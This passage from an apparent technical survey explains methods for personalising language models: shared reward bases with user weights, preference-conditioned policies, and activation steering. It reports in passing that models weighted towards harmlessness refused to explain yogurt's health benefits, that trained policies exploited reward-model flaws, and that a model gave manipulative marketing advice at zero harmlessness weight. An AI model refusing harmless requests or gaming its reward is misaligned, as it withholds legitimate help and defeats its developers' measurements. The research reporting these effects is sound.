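The term −L² is the same for all users, and a² cancels in a comparison of two answers. The only personal term left is 2aL, which is again a weight multiplied by a feature. If Ana's ideal is 100 words and Ben's is 500, they disagree about which of those two lengths is better, but both prefer 500 words to 1,000 because the shared term penalises very long answers. Chen and colleagues derive the same split for embeddings with many dimensions, provided that the map from embeddings to the space of ideal points is linear. Their practical models use a small neural network for this map, so the split holds only approximately, if at all, in those models.

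PAL learns K prototype points and places each user at a weighted average of them, rather than learning a separate ideal point for each user. The weights are again non-negative and add up to one. If the prototypes are at 100 and 500 words, a user who wants 300 words gets a weight of one half on each, but PAL can't represent a user who wants 50 or 800. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL fails for new users who fall outside the region between the prototypes. A second version of PAL replaces the distance with a direction that varies with the prompt. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of their general formula.

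One of Chen and colleagues' experiments matches the case of Ana and Ben almost exactly. Most users always preferred the longer of two summaries of a Reddit post, while a minority preferred the shorter. A language model trained on the pooled choices predicted 59% of them correctly. An earlier personalised method reached 91% for users in its training data but 55% for new users, whom it treated as all alike. PAL reached 93% for training users and 92% for new users after ten comparisons from each new user.

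The paper also offers a theoretical reason why so few comparisons can be enough. For an embedding with D dimensions, K prototypes, N training users and m comparisons from a new user, the excess prediction error is at most about

√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m),

leaving out constants and logarithms. The term √(K/m) is the cost of placing the new user. It depends on K and not on the thousands of dimensions of the embedding, so a user described by six weights needs comparisons in proportion to six. The other term is the cost of learning the shared part, and it is less encouraging. It becomes small only when N is much larger than D², which for an embedding of 4,096 numbers is about 17 million. This is an upper bound, so the method may work with far fewer users, but for datasets the size of PRISM the theorem guarantees very little.

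### Weights that allow for uncertainty

LoRe, PReF and PAL each give a user a single set of weights, whether the user has made three comparisons or three hundred. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, April 2026) combines shared basis functions with an encoder like VPL's. Its method, Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), turns each comparison into a bell curve that represents a guess about the user and its margin of error. It then merges the curves, giving more influence to the narrower ones. If one comparison gives a value of +1 with variance 0.25 and another gives −1 with variance 1, the merged guess is 0.6 with variance 0.2.

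Each basis function also has a bell curve in the same space. VRF measures how far the user's curve is from each of these in both position and width, and gives the nearest basis functions the largest weights. The weights are positive and add up to one.

Under the merging rule, the variance of the result depends only on the variances of the separate guesses, so two comparisons that contradict each other leave no more uncertainty than two that agree. Lee and colleagues want the variance to reflect both scarce data and varied tastes, but it can reflect a user's varied tastes only if the encoder happens to assign higher variances to that user's individual comparisons.

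VRF also moves its predictions closer to 50% when the basis functions disagree. Suppose a user has weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and one basis function scores answer A 3 points above answer B while the other scores it 1 point below. The weighted average is 1, which would normally give A a 73% chance of being preferred, but VRF lowers this to 65%. The formula can't distinguish a user whose tastes are still unclear from one who cares equally about brevity and formality, though the second user's choices may still be predictable. The adjustment never changes which answer the model favours, so it affects accuracy only through training.

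Lee and colleagues compared all four methods on PersonalLLM, a dataset in which each simulated user's score for an answer is a weighted average of scores from ten reward models. These are their results for the most varied users:

| | Permitted weights | Accuracy, users in training | Accuracy, new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single shared reward | – | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| PAL | Non-negative, sum to one | 88.8% | 89.3% |
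| LoRe | Non-negative, sum to one | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| PReF | Any sign | 94.4% | 81.1% |
| VRF | Positive, sum to one | 95.6% | 95.1% |

PReF seems to have overfitted, since it did well for the users it was trained on but worse than the shared reward for new ones. The data may also favour VRF. PersonalLLM creates its users with non-negative weights that add up to one, so no user is another's exact opposite and negative weights don't help. Bose and colleagues had reported that LoRe beat the shared reward by 94% to 86% on the same kind of data with a different underlying model, though a formatting error affected at least some of LoRe's published accuracies. The ranking of these methods is so far still very uncertain.

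VRF has a clearer advantage in speed. Its encoder produced a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, not counting the time to read the comparisons, while the methods that fit weights step by step took 83 to 114 milliseconds.

### Different weights, same predictions

A person's weights depend on which basis functions the system happened to learn, and the data don't settle that choice. Take any K × K matrix R that has an inverse, replace V with VR, and replace every user's weights w with R⁻¹w. The reward uses only their product, and

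(VR)(R⁻¹w) = V(RR⁻¹)w = Vw.

Every reward and every prediction stays the same, so no amount of comparison data can show which version is right. The individual columns of V are therefore not identifiable.

In the table above, Ana's weights on brevity and formality were (2, 1) and Ben's were (−2, 1). Another training run might learn "brevity plus formality" and "brevity minus formality" as its basis functions. Ana's weights would then be (1.5, 0.5) and Ben's (−0.5, −1.5). The original weights made it obvious that both like formality, but neither of the new weights shows this on its own. The average of their weights changes from (0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5), but the population direction is still formality alone.

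Directions such as V w̄ and V w_u are therefore safe to compare between training runs, but the weights are not, which makes it harder to let users read their weights. The penalty that Shenfeld and colleagues put on large weights only partly solves this problem. It stops the weights from growing very large while the basis functions shrink to compensate, but it doesn't rule out rotations of the basis, because they leave the sum of squared weights unchanged.

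Requiring non-negative weights further narrows the choice of columns and weights, but doesn't always leave only one option. Suppose the columns are v and −v, and two users have weights (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). Their directions are 0.5v and −0.5v. Columns of 0.5v and −0.5v with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) would give the same directions, but each user would then appear to match a single column instead of a mixture of both.

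### How many numbers a person needs

More basis functions can capture finer differences between people, but each one adds a weight that the system has to learn from the same few comparisons. To find the best number, Shenfeld and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of their table of choices, which show how much of the variation each successive dimension accounts for. The eigenvalues fell steeply until about the sixth, then levelled off. With 40 replies from each user, using more than six basis functions also improved accuracy little.

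These figures come from the version of PRISM in which GPT-4o played the participants, so they may reflect the number of distinctions GPT-4o draws when it reads a profile more than the number that exist between real people. Lee and colleagues used PRISM's actual ratings and got their best results with 12 basis functions. On two other datasets, 8 worked best, but in all three cases changing the number made only a small difference.

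In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) used a different method and arrived at a larger number. They took 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, and had GPT-4o suggest why each person preferred the winner. This produced 4,469 distinct reasons, which GPT-4o grouped into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the data, and these cover over 89% of the original reasons. Clarity was the most common, in 48% of choices, followed by thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%).

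As a check, 50 people looked at some of the same comparisons and picked likely reasons from a list. They chose "other reason(s)" only about 8% of the time. But like GPT-4o, they were explaining strangers' choices, so their agreement shows that the reasons are plausible without confirming why the original people chose as they did.

Vodrahalli and colleagues describe the 21 categories as capturing variation between individuals, but they counted reasons across a whole population and did not estimate any one person's weights. Describing a person could take far fewer than 21 weights. Nearly everyone presumably wants accurate answers, so accuracy belongs mainly in the population direction and does little to distinguish Ana from Ben. Thoroughness and conciseness are separate categories, but one signed weight on length might cover much of both. Describing a person could also take more than 21 weights,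 because "clarity" alone combines 474 of the original reasons, and two people who both value clarity may want different things.

### How varied the users must be

The system can learn basis functions only from differences that show up in people's choices, however many functions the developer chooses. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) gives a condition for when a group of users is varied enough for the system to learn them.

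Kang studies a system that repeatedly shows answers to a fixed group of users, records what they choose, and updates its basis functions and weights. Regret is the reward a user loses when the system's top-ranked answer isn't the user's real favourite. Kang asks whether total regret eventually stops growing.

Let g(x, y) be the error in the learned basis functions for one answer, a list of K numbers. For a user with weights λ, the error in the reward is λᵀg. If this is zero for every user, nobody's choices can reveal the mistake. Averaged over users, prompts and answers, the squared error in the reward is

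E[gᵀ G g], where G is the average of λλᵀ over users.

Kang's diversity condition requires this average to stay above some positive level for every set of wrong basis functions that is paired with nearly correct weights and still leads to regret, so errors that never change anyone's top answer don't matter. A simpler condition, sufficient but not necessary, is that G has full rank, meaning that the users' weight vectors together span all K dimensions.

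Ana's (2, 1) and Ben's (−2, 1) meet the simpler requirement for two basis functions. If Dan, whose weights are (4, 2), replaced Ben, the requirement would no longer be met, because Dan's weights are twice Ana's. He has the same preferences and is only more decisive. A system could then overstate brevity by 1 and understate formality by 2, and the errors would not show up in either person's choices. The error in Ana's reward would be 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, and the error in Dan's would be 4 × 1 − 2 × 2 = 0.

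By the theorem, if the diversity condition holds, the total regret of a system that simply fits the data so far and acts on the result never exceeds a fixed limit. For learning from a stored dataset, the number of comparisons needed grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable regret, so each tenfold reduction in ε requires the same number of extra comparisons. If the condition fails, the total regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. At that minimum rate, it would be about twice as high after a million rounds as after a thousand.

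Kang also assumes that the possible reward functions form a compact, continuous family, and that each user's favourite answer beats the next best by a fixed margin. These assumptions appear to guarantee the diversity condition. An error that is almost invisible in everyone's choices barely changes anyone's rewards, and with a fixed margin it then can't change anyone's favourite, so it causes no regret. The theorem about stored data relies only on these assumptions, not on diversity. If that reasoning is right, the lower bound for groups that lack diversity applies to no cases. Regret levelled off in Kang's simulation, but this doesn't help decide the matter because the only group included, ten users with ten basis functions, was diverse.

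The stronger reason to want varied users is that an undetected error can make rewards wrong for people who join later, whom the theorem doesn't cover. The error that Ana and Dan could never reveal leaves both their rewards correct. But if Ben joins and the system gives him his true weights of (−2, 1), the error in his reward is −2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = −4. The system keeps the basis functions fixed when it fits a new user, and changing Ben's weights can't correct his reward for every answer if the error varies from one answer to another.

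## Training a model to follow preference weights given as input

Basis functions and user weights give every answer a score. The simplest way to steer a chatbot's responses with these scores is re-ranking, in which the chatbot writes several answers and the system returns the one that scores highest under the user's weights. The alternative is a preference-conditioned policy, a language model trained to take the weights as input along with the prompt and answer accordingly.

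### The ideal policy, and re-ranking as a substitute

Let r(x, y) be a list of scores for an answer, one for each objective, such as helpfulness or brevity. For a user with weights w, the combined reward is the weighted sum w·r(x, y). As in ordinary RLHF, training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the trained policy π and the original model π_ref. That divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers, so training maximises the average of

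w·r − β log(π / π_ref) = −β log[π / (π_ref · e^(w·r/β))].

Dividing π_ref · e^(w·r/β) by its total over all answers turns it into a probability distribution, π_w, and changes the expression only by a constant. What remains is −β times the divergence between π and π_w, which is largest when the two are identical. The ideal policy, as Lee, Cho and Park also state in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), is therefore

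π_w(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(w·r(x, y) / β).

Here a smaller β gives the rewards more influence, the reverse of its role in Halpern and colleagues' formula.

Suppose the original model writes a short answer 10% of the time and a long one 90%. Short answers score 1 on brevity and 0 on detail, and long ones the reverse. If Ana's weights are 0.8 on brevity and 0.2 on detail and β is 0.25, her ideal policy multiplies the odds of a short answer by e^(0.6/0.25), or about 11, which raises its probability from 10% to 55%. Ben has the opposite weights, so his ideal policy writes a short answer 1% of the time.

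Re-ranking can only choose among answers that the original model writes. In this example, eight attempts include at least one short answer 57% of the time, but that falls to 8% if only 1% of the model's answers are short. The system must also generate eight answers for every reply. However, re-ranking doesn't require further training of the language model, and it works with any reward, including one with negative weights or unnamed basis functions. The reward model can also take example comparisons in place of weights, as in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026). With two objectives and a fixed set of answers, shifting weight from detail to brevity can never make re-ranking pick a less brief answer, which isn't guaranteed with a trained policy.

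### Where the idea came from

The first systems of this kind, SteerLM (2023) and Rewards-in-Context (2024), were reward-conditioned models, which take target scores in the prompt. During training, the prompt includes the scores of the answer that follows it, so the model learns what an answer with, for example, high helpfulness and low humour looks like. At run time, the developer fills in the scores that the user wants. The method is simple because the model just learns to imitate scored examples, but it requires knowing the range of each reward in advance. Using preference weights also requires a rule for converting them into target scores.

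Rewarded soups, also from 2023, trains one model per objective and averages their parameters in proportion to the user's weights. Ana would get 0.8 times the brevity model plus 0.2 times the detail model. Two training runs then cover every weighting, but the quality of the blended models' answers isn't checked during training. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) developed a related method in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*. They train one model on people's choices and another on the same choices reversed, subtract the second model's parameters from the first's, and add a scaled version of the difference to a base model. They call this difference a "preference vector", though it represents a change to a model's parameters rather than a description of a person.

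### How current methods pass the weights to the model

Most of the 2026 methods use reinforcement learning to train one model on w·r for many values of w. The simplest way to supply w is to put it in the prompt. Lee, Cho and Park's MAESTRO begins its prompts with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each objective. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Multi-Objective Control (MOC), which puts the weights after special markers instead.

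LambdaMix builds the weights into the model's parameters. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, freeze the original model and give each objective an adapter, a small set of trainable changes to the parameters. With two objectives, a layer's parameters become

W₀ + c(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂),

where W₀ is the frozen part, D₁ and D₂ are the adapters and c is a constant. This resembles rewarded soups, except that the adapters train together. For each update, the system picks a w, mixes the adapters accordingly, has the mixed model write answers, and scores them with the same w. Using w in both places turned out to be essential. With the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B, changing w moved average helpfulness by up to 1.93 points. When training varied only the mixture or only the reward weights, the range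 was at most 0.14.

Another approach combines predictions at run time. If the weights add up to one, the formula for π_w is equivalent to

π_w ∝ π₁^(w₁) · π₂^(w₂) · …,

where π₁ is the ideal policy for the first objective alone, and so on. A system can therefore blend one set of predictions per objective, although doing this word by word only approximates the formula, which applies to whole answers. *MATO* (2026) blends predictions in this way and adjusts the blend as the answer progresses. In its tests, methods that required training generally did worse than those that didn't, and were more likely to exploit flaws in the reward models. Methods that simply described all the preferences in one prompt produced good answers but responded poorly to changes in the weights.

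Like LoRe, nearly all these systems require weights that are non-negative and add up to one, so to serve Ben, a developer has to add a separate objective for detail. A prompt such as MAESTRO's also requires a name for each objective, and inferred basis functions don't have names. The weights usually come from the user or developer, but in *Meta-Aligner*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a small network to predict them from each prompt.

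### What linear weights cannot express

Adding up weighted scores rules out some reasonable preferences. Suppose a chatbot can give three answers, and w is the weight on helpfulness, leaving 1 − w for brevity:

| | Helpfulness | Brevity | Combined reward | At w = 0.5 | At w = 0.6 | At w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.70w | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.30w | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
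| C | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.46 + 0.20w | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The best answer switches from B to A as w rises past 0.6. C beats A only when w is below 0.52 and beats B only when w is above 0.68, so no weight makes C the best, even though neither A nor B beats it on both objectives. If Ana needs an answer that scores at least 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for brevity, only C qualifies, but she can't get it by choosing a value of w.

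Tchebycheff scalarisation, an established alternative to weighted sums, can select C. It measures how far each answer falls below the best available score on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by that objective's weight, and selects the answer whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. The best scores here are 0.90 and 0.80. With equal weights, the largest shortfalls are 0.30 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.17 for C, so the formula selects C.

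The limitation is less severe for a policy that chooses at random. Writing A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time gives average scores of 0.66 and 0.56, which is better than C. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) explains that for policies with a KL penalty, and under some technical conditions, linear weights can reach every optimal trade-off between average scores. But Ana reads one answer at a time, and a mixture of A and B never gives her C. The penalty does leave C some probability. If the original model writes all three equally often, the ideal policy at w = 0.6 writes C 25% of the time when β is 0.1, but less than 1% when β is 0.01.

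A weight of 60% also doesn't mean that the user gets 60% of something. He and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated fisherman who spends 200 steps either fishing or gathering wood, with a 50% chance of success at each step. The total is about 100 items however the fisherman divides the time, so any weight on wood above one half means that gathering only wood maximizes the weighted sum. Agents they trained on this sum often ended up with mostly one resource.

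Even when behaviour changes smoothly, equal steps in the weight can produce very unequal changes in the answers. Jiang and colleagues propose rescaling the weight to correct this. Their method trains policies at several weights, measures the distance between the policies' average scores, and calculates how much of the total distance lies below each weight. It then chooses new weights that are equally far apart in score, so that moving a slider halfway moves the scores halfway along the curve. This wouldn't help a system that always picks the best of A, B and C, because it has no results between A and B.

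### Training on random weights

Most methods draw w at random during training and maximise the average reward. A flexible enough model would then learn the best policy for every w, because improving its answers for one user would never make them worse for another. In practice, users share the same parameters and a limited amount of training, so improvements for different users can conflict.

Suppose 10% of the preference weights drawn in training are hard for a model to follow. One model scores 0.8 on the easy weights and 0.3 on the hard ones, and another scores 0.7 and 0.4. Training that maximizes the average score selects the first model, which averages 0.75 against 0.67, even though it is worse for users with hard weights. Lee, Cho and Park prove the general version. If hard weights are drawn with probability ε, a change that adds Δ to the easy scores and subtracts Δ from the hard ones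 raises the average by (1 − 2ε)Δ. Maximizing the average therefore favours the change whenever hard weights make up less than half of the draws.

A developer could draw the hard weights more often, but it isn't obvious beforehand which ones are hard. Lee, Cho and Park drew weights from Dirichlet distributions with different parameters. For two objectives, (1, 1) makes every split equally likely, (5, 5) favours even splits, and (0.5, 0.5) favours lopsided ones. Of these three, (5, 5) worked best for harmlessness against helpfulness and worst for humour against helpfulness.

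### An adversarial preference distribution

MAESTRO, which Lee, Cho and Park published in October 2026, adjusts the distribution during training. Its objective is

max over the model, min over α, of E[w·r], with w drawn from Dirichlet(α).

The part of the system that changes α is called the adversary, because it lowers the average reward that the model is trained to raise. α starts at (1, 1). In each round, the model answers eight prompts with weights drawn from the current distribution, and the adversary changes α to make weights that got low combined scores more likely. The model then answers 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution and trains on the rewards. The system replaces each score with roughly the share of scores in the batch that are lower, so that an objective with large raw scores doesn't dominate the adversary's update. Poddar and colleagues rescaled rewards in a similar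 way.

The adversary controls a distribution over w because targeting only the worst w would make training unstable as the worst w changed. Limits on α keep the distribution from narrowing to a single w.

Lee, Cho and Park tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is old and small by 2026 standards. They compared it with Rewards-in-Context, rewarded soups, Bone Soups (a variant that blends models trained on uneven mixtures of the objectives) and Panacea, which builds the preference weights into an adapter and draws them from a fixed distribution. In the table, "area" is the hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that a method's results match or beat. It grows when results are better or more varied. "Worst" is the combined reward at the preference weights where the method does worst.

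| | Harmless–helpful: area | Worst | Humour–helpful: area | Worst | Summaries: area | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 5.54 | 0.35 | 0.92 | −0.27 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | 6.98 | 0.67 | 1.47 | −0.18 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 4.55 | −0.05 | 1.32 | −0.24 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 4.46 | 0.20 | 0.79 | −0.62 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.87 | 1.08 | 1.48 | −0.28 |

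MAESTRO clearly did best on the two assistant tasks. It took 9 hours on one graphics processor, compared with at least 18.5 for the other methods and 102 for training a separate model at each of 11 weightings. The summarization task required summaries that were both good and faithful to the original post. There, MAESTRO only tied with Bone Soups on area and came fourth of five on the worst case, which it was designed to improve. Lee, Cho and Park attribute this to a lack of conflict between the objectives, which leaves little trade-off to learn.

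The methods in the table also differ in other ways, so it doesn't isolate the adversary's contribution. A more direct test compared MAESTRO with the same system using the three fixed distributions in place of the adversary. The adversary gave a modest improvement when trading off harmlessness against helpfulness, and a larger one when trading off humour against helpfulness.

It is less certain why the adversary helps. It moves towards weights with low scores, which are not necessarily the weights where the model has most left to learn. In the example with A, B and C, a perfect system scores 0.80 at w = 0 and 0.90 at w = 1, but only 0.62 at w = 0.6. The adversary would keep drawing weights near 0.6 even though the system could not improve there. Measuring how far a model falls short of the best possible score at each w would require training the separate models that the method is meant to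 avoid. Lee, Cho and Park report that the adversary concentrates on weights between the extremes. That makes its advantage on humour and helpfulness puzzling, since the fixed distribution that favoured even splits did worst there. Perhaps it helps that the adversary's distribution starts out uniform and shifts gradually.

The meaning of each weight also depends entirely on its reward model. On one dataset, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused to explain the health benefits of yogurt, because the harmlessness reward model gave such refusals high scores. When Lee, Cho and Park rescored the answers with other reward models, MAESTRO kept its lead, but the scores of Rewards-in-Context fell sharply.

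### How closely the answers follow the weights

He et al. trained MOC to match the requested weights, w, as well as to earn a high weighted reward. They put the rewards on a similar scale to the weights, then added a penalty when the average rewards were too far from w. If a user gives humour a weight of 0.2, the penalty can push humour down as well as up.

Kendall's tau measures how closely the order of the answers matches the order the weights call for. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and 0 means they have no relationship. With two objectives and 11 weightings, MOC scored 1.00 on both tasks. With three objectives, its average fell to 0.66, with 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.65 for humour and 0.51 for helpfulness. Rewards-in-Context averaged 0.33.

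The penalty accounts for much of this. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B and two objectives, tau was 0.96 with the penalty and 0.56 without it. This means that one of the 55 pairs of weightings was in the wrong order with the penalty, and twelve were without it. Training on the weighted reward alone, as most methods do, may therefore not be enough to make a model follow the weights reliably.

But tau measures only order. If helpfulness rose from 0.500 to 0.510 in eleven steps, tau could be 1.00 even though no user would notice the difference. Rewarded soups also scored 1.00 and 0.96 on the two-objective tasks, so the measure doesn't separate the methods very well.

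Karouzos and Aletras measured the size of the changes too. They built their own versions of several methods on Qwen3.5-9B and raised the weight on each objective from 0 to 1 in ten steps:

| | Range of helpfulness | Range of harmlessness | Steps in the wrong direction (helpfulness, harmlessness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1.93 | 1.98 | 1, 0 |
| Weights in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.38 | 3, 2 |
| MOC | 0.19 | 0.15 | 6, 4 |
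| Panacea | 0.16 | 0.12 | 5, 5 |

In this test, MOC and Panacea barely responded to the preference weights, and about half of their small changes went the wrong way, as they would by chance. Both did similarly on the larger Qwen3.6-27B. Karouzos and Aletras used a different training algorithm, smaller adapters and a much lower learning rate than He and colleagues, so these results don't refute the ones He and colleagues reported. MAESTRO also puts its weights in the prompt and achieved a wide range of behaviour, so putting them there is probably not the obstacle. Similarly, MO-ODPO's answers hardly varied in Lee, Cho and Park's set-up, although its developers had reported a wide range. How well a model follows preference weights seems to depend heavily on the details of training, and a method's published results may not carry over to another model.

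All these figures are averages over many prompts, and the score for a single answer can move in the opposite direction from the weight. Karouzos and Aletras asked a LambdaMix model about manipulative marketing techniques. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model declined, offered ethical strategies, and scored 10.6 for harmlessness. That score fell to 5.8 at equal weights, but rose to 7.8 with all the weight on helpfulness. Because users could set the harmlessness weight to zero, they recommend that developers test the available settings for harmful answers and restrict those settings where necessary.

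## Adding preference and persona directions to a model's activations

Activation steering adds a steering vector to a model's activations as the model generates text, leaving its parameters unchanged. Unlike a preference-conditioned policy, the model doesn't need to be trained to use a user's preference weights.

### How a steering vector changes an answer

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers the token has a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that the next layer takes as its input. From the final hidden state, the model computes how likely each possible next token is. Steering replaces the hidden state h at one chosen layer with

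h + αv,

where v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. At α = 0 the model behaves as usual, and a negative α pushes its answers the opposite way.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, averaging (2, 5) over short answers and (6, 4) over long ones. Subtracting the long average from the short one gives v = (−4, 1), a direction towards brevity. If the model reaches the state (5, 7) while answering Ana, steering with α = 0.5 changes it to (3, 7.5), which is closer to the short-answer average. For Ben, α = −0.5 changes it to (7, 6.5). The later layers use the altered state, which changes the probabilities of the next token. The system repeats the addition for every token it writes.

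The vector picks up every average difference between the two sets of text, intended or not. If the short answers were also ruder, steering towards brevity would make Ana's chatbot ruder too. For a named trait, researchers can reduce this problem by having one model answer the same questions in both styles. The problem is harder to reduce for an individual's tastes, because nobody has named them and the person hasn't supplied matching pairs of good and bad answers.

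### A vector from requests for changes

Ordinary conversations contain something close to such pairs. When Ana replies "make it shorter", the model's next answer should suit her better than its first one did. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, turn these changes into a vector. For each of a user's S conversations, they take the average hidden state over the first answer, h₀, and over a later answer, h₁. The user's vector is the average difference:

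v = (1/S) · Σ (h₁ − h₀).

Averaging is meant to separate a user's lasting tastes from everything else that changes during a conversation. Ana might ask for a shorter answer about tax and later for a shorter recipe. The changes specific to tax and cooking should partly cancel, while the shift towards brevity remains because it occurs both times. The method worked best with the last answer in each conversation rather than the answer after the user's first request.

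Wang and colleagues tested this on 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles. A language model played each user in 60 conversations about trending topics. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the same profile and judged answers on ten new topics. Steering raised the average Elo rating, a score used in chess, from 1364 to 1605 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and from 1342 to 1592 for the 32-billion-parameter version. Under the usual Elo formula, gaps of that size mean the steered model would win about 80% of direct comparisons with the unsteered one.

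A large part of this gain may have little to do with the individual user. Wang and colleagues also steered with other users' vectors, in a test covering just five target users. The user's own vector beat the others by only 32 to 105 points, which means it won 55% to 65% of comparisons. Perhaps most people who ask for changes want similar ones, such as more concrete detail, so anyone's vector improves the first answer. Reversing a user's vector made the answers much worse, by 240 to 282 points for the best version, but this doesn't show that the vector is specific to that user, because reversing a direction that improves answers for everybody would have the same effect.

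The profiles listed jobs and education but no preferences about answers, so the model playing the user and the model acting as judge both had to infer those preferences from the profile. The test therefore shows that UPSHIFT can recover preferences that two models associate with a profile, which may differ from those of the person the profile describes.

The vector replaces past conversations in the prompt, but it may still contain private information from them. It works only with the model it came from and may need to be recomputed when that model is updated. Developers also need access to the model's internal activations, which companies that offer a model only through a text interface don't provide. A single vector can't represent a wish for both brief emails and detailed proofs, so Wang and colleagues suggest choosing among several directions based on the query.

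### A vector from a person's own writing

Other methods start from text the user has written, such as reviews and posts. They help a model write as Ana would, while UPSHIFT changes how the model answers her. These aims are a little different, since someone who writes chatty messages may still want formal reports.

*SteerX* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) builds on two such methods. The first has a model write a neutral text for each task the user once completed, then averages the differences between the hidden states of the user's texts and the neutral ones to get a style vector. The second computes an influence vector by comparing the scores the model gives to possible next tokens with and without the user's history in the prompt. It adds a multiple of the difference to those scores and does not change a hidden layer.

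Both use everything the user wrote, including stock phrases and details that belong to the subject. SteerX tries to keep only the words that reflect the person. For each token in an old text, it computes

Δ = log p(token | the user's other texts) − log p(token | no user texts).

If the other texts raise a token's probability from 2% to 6%, Δ is log 3, or about 1.1. If they raise it from 50% to 55%, Δ is about 0.1. SteerX keeps tokens whose Δ is above a threshold of 1.0 for reviews and 0.7 for posts. The 0.7 threshold requires a token to become about twice as likely. A language model then rewrites the remaining fragments as a fluent description of the user's style. SteerX uses this description to compute the influence vector, or blends it into the style vector.

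The formula doesn't fully separate taste from topic. If Ana reviews mostly horror films, her other reviews make the word "haunted" more likely, whether or not she likes haunted houses. Zhao and colleagues also retrieve the user's past texts that best match the current task, so those texts are more likely to share its topic.

Unlike UPSHIFT, SteerX was tested on text by real people. Zhao and colleagues took the 100 most active users from a set of Amazon film and television reviews and from a set of Reddit posts. They asked Qwen3 to write what the user would have written, then measured the overlap with the real text using a standard score called METEOR, shown here out of 100:

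| | Reviews, 8B model | Reviews, 14B model | Posts, 8B model | Posts, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 19.1 | 18.8 | 16.5 | 19.5 |
| Two past texts in the prompt | 20.9 | 21.8 | 19.1 | 22.2 |
| Past texts and style vector | 21.0 | 22.0 | 19.0 | 21.5 |
| The same with SteerX | 21.4 | 21.9 | 19.4 | 21.5 |
| Past texts and influence vector | 21.7 | 21.8 | 20.9 | 22.4 |
| The same with SteerX | 22.4 | 22.4 | 20.9 | 23.3 |

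Most of the improvement came from putting two of the user's texts in the prompt. The plain style vector then added almost nothing, and it slightly lowered the score on posts. SteerX scored at most 0.9 points higher than the method it modified, though with the influence vector it had the highest score in every column. Overlap is a crude measure of style, because a review can match Ana's words without matching her tone.

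Zhao and colleagues also mention PPlug, which encodes a user's history as a soft prompt. A soft prompt is one or more learned vectors that enter the model at its input layer, where the embeddings of the prompt's words normally go. The model processes these vectors as if they were words, though they needn't correspond to any actual word. Like Variational Preference Learning, PPlug needs a trained encoder, whereas computing a steering vector requires only averaging and subtraction.

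### Letting people set or correct the direction

Users can also control a steering vector directly. With a cost vector that runs from budget to luxury, for example, a model asked where to eat dinner might suggest an affordable chain at one end and a Michelin-starred restaurant at the other. One user study compared three chatbots steered this way, called Select, Calibrate and Learn, which differed in how they determined the user's setting. Wang and colleagues cite the study as a sign that users value direct control over the strength of steering.

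Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, used feedback to adjust the steering of a proactive assistant, which offers reminders and suggestions without being asked. People differ considerably in how much of this they will tolerate. The researchers first fine-tuned the assistant on the simulated weekly routines of 1,000 invented people. It then adapted to each real user through activation steering on that user's own device, based on the user's simple reactions to what it did.

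In a study with 34 participants, people more often preferred the personalised assistant's responses, and reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted over several sessions. Their judgments are better evidence than a simulated judge's. But the assistant had also been fine-tuned, so these results can't all be attributed to steering, and participants may simply have grown used to the assistant. In a separate simulation, steering performed about as well as RLHF.

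### Persona vectors, and traits that resist steering

A persona is the character a model plays. In July 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced Anthropic's persona vectors, which are steering vectors for traits of character such as evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, adapted the method to 36 preferences about writing. It has four steps:

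1. A strong language model (here Claude 3.7 Sonnet) writes instructions to show a trait, instructions to avoid it, and unrelated questions such as "What makes a good cup of coffee?"
2. The model that researchers want to steer answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. A judge model scores each answer for the trait from 0 to 100, and researchers discard any answer that falls on the wrong side of 50.
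4. The vector is the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups, as before.

The same vector can serve as a detector. If a hidden state points strongly along the sycophancy vector, the model is probably processing or producing sycophantic text.

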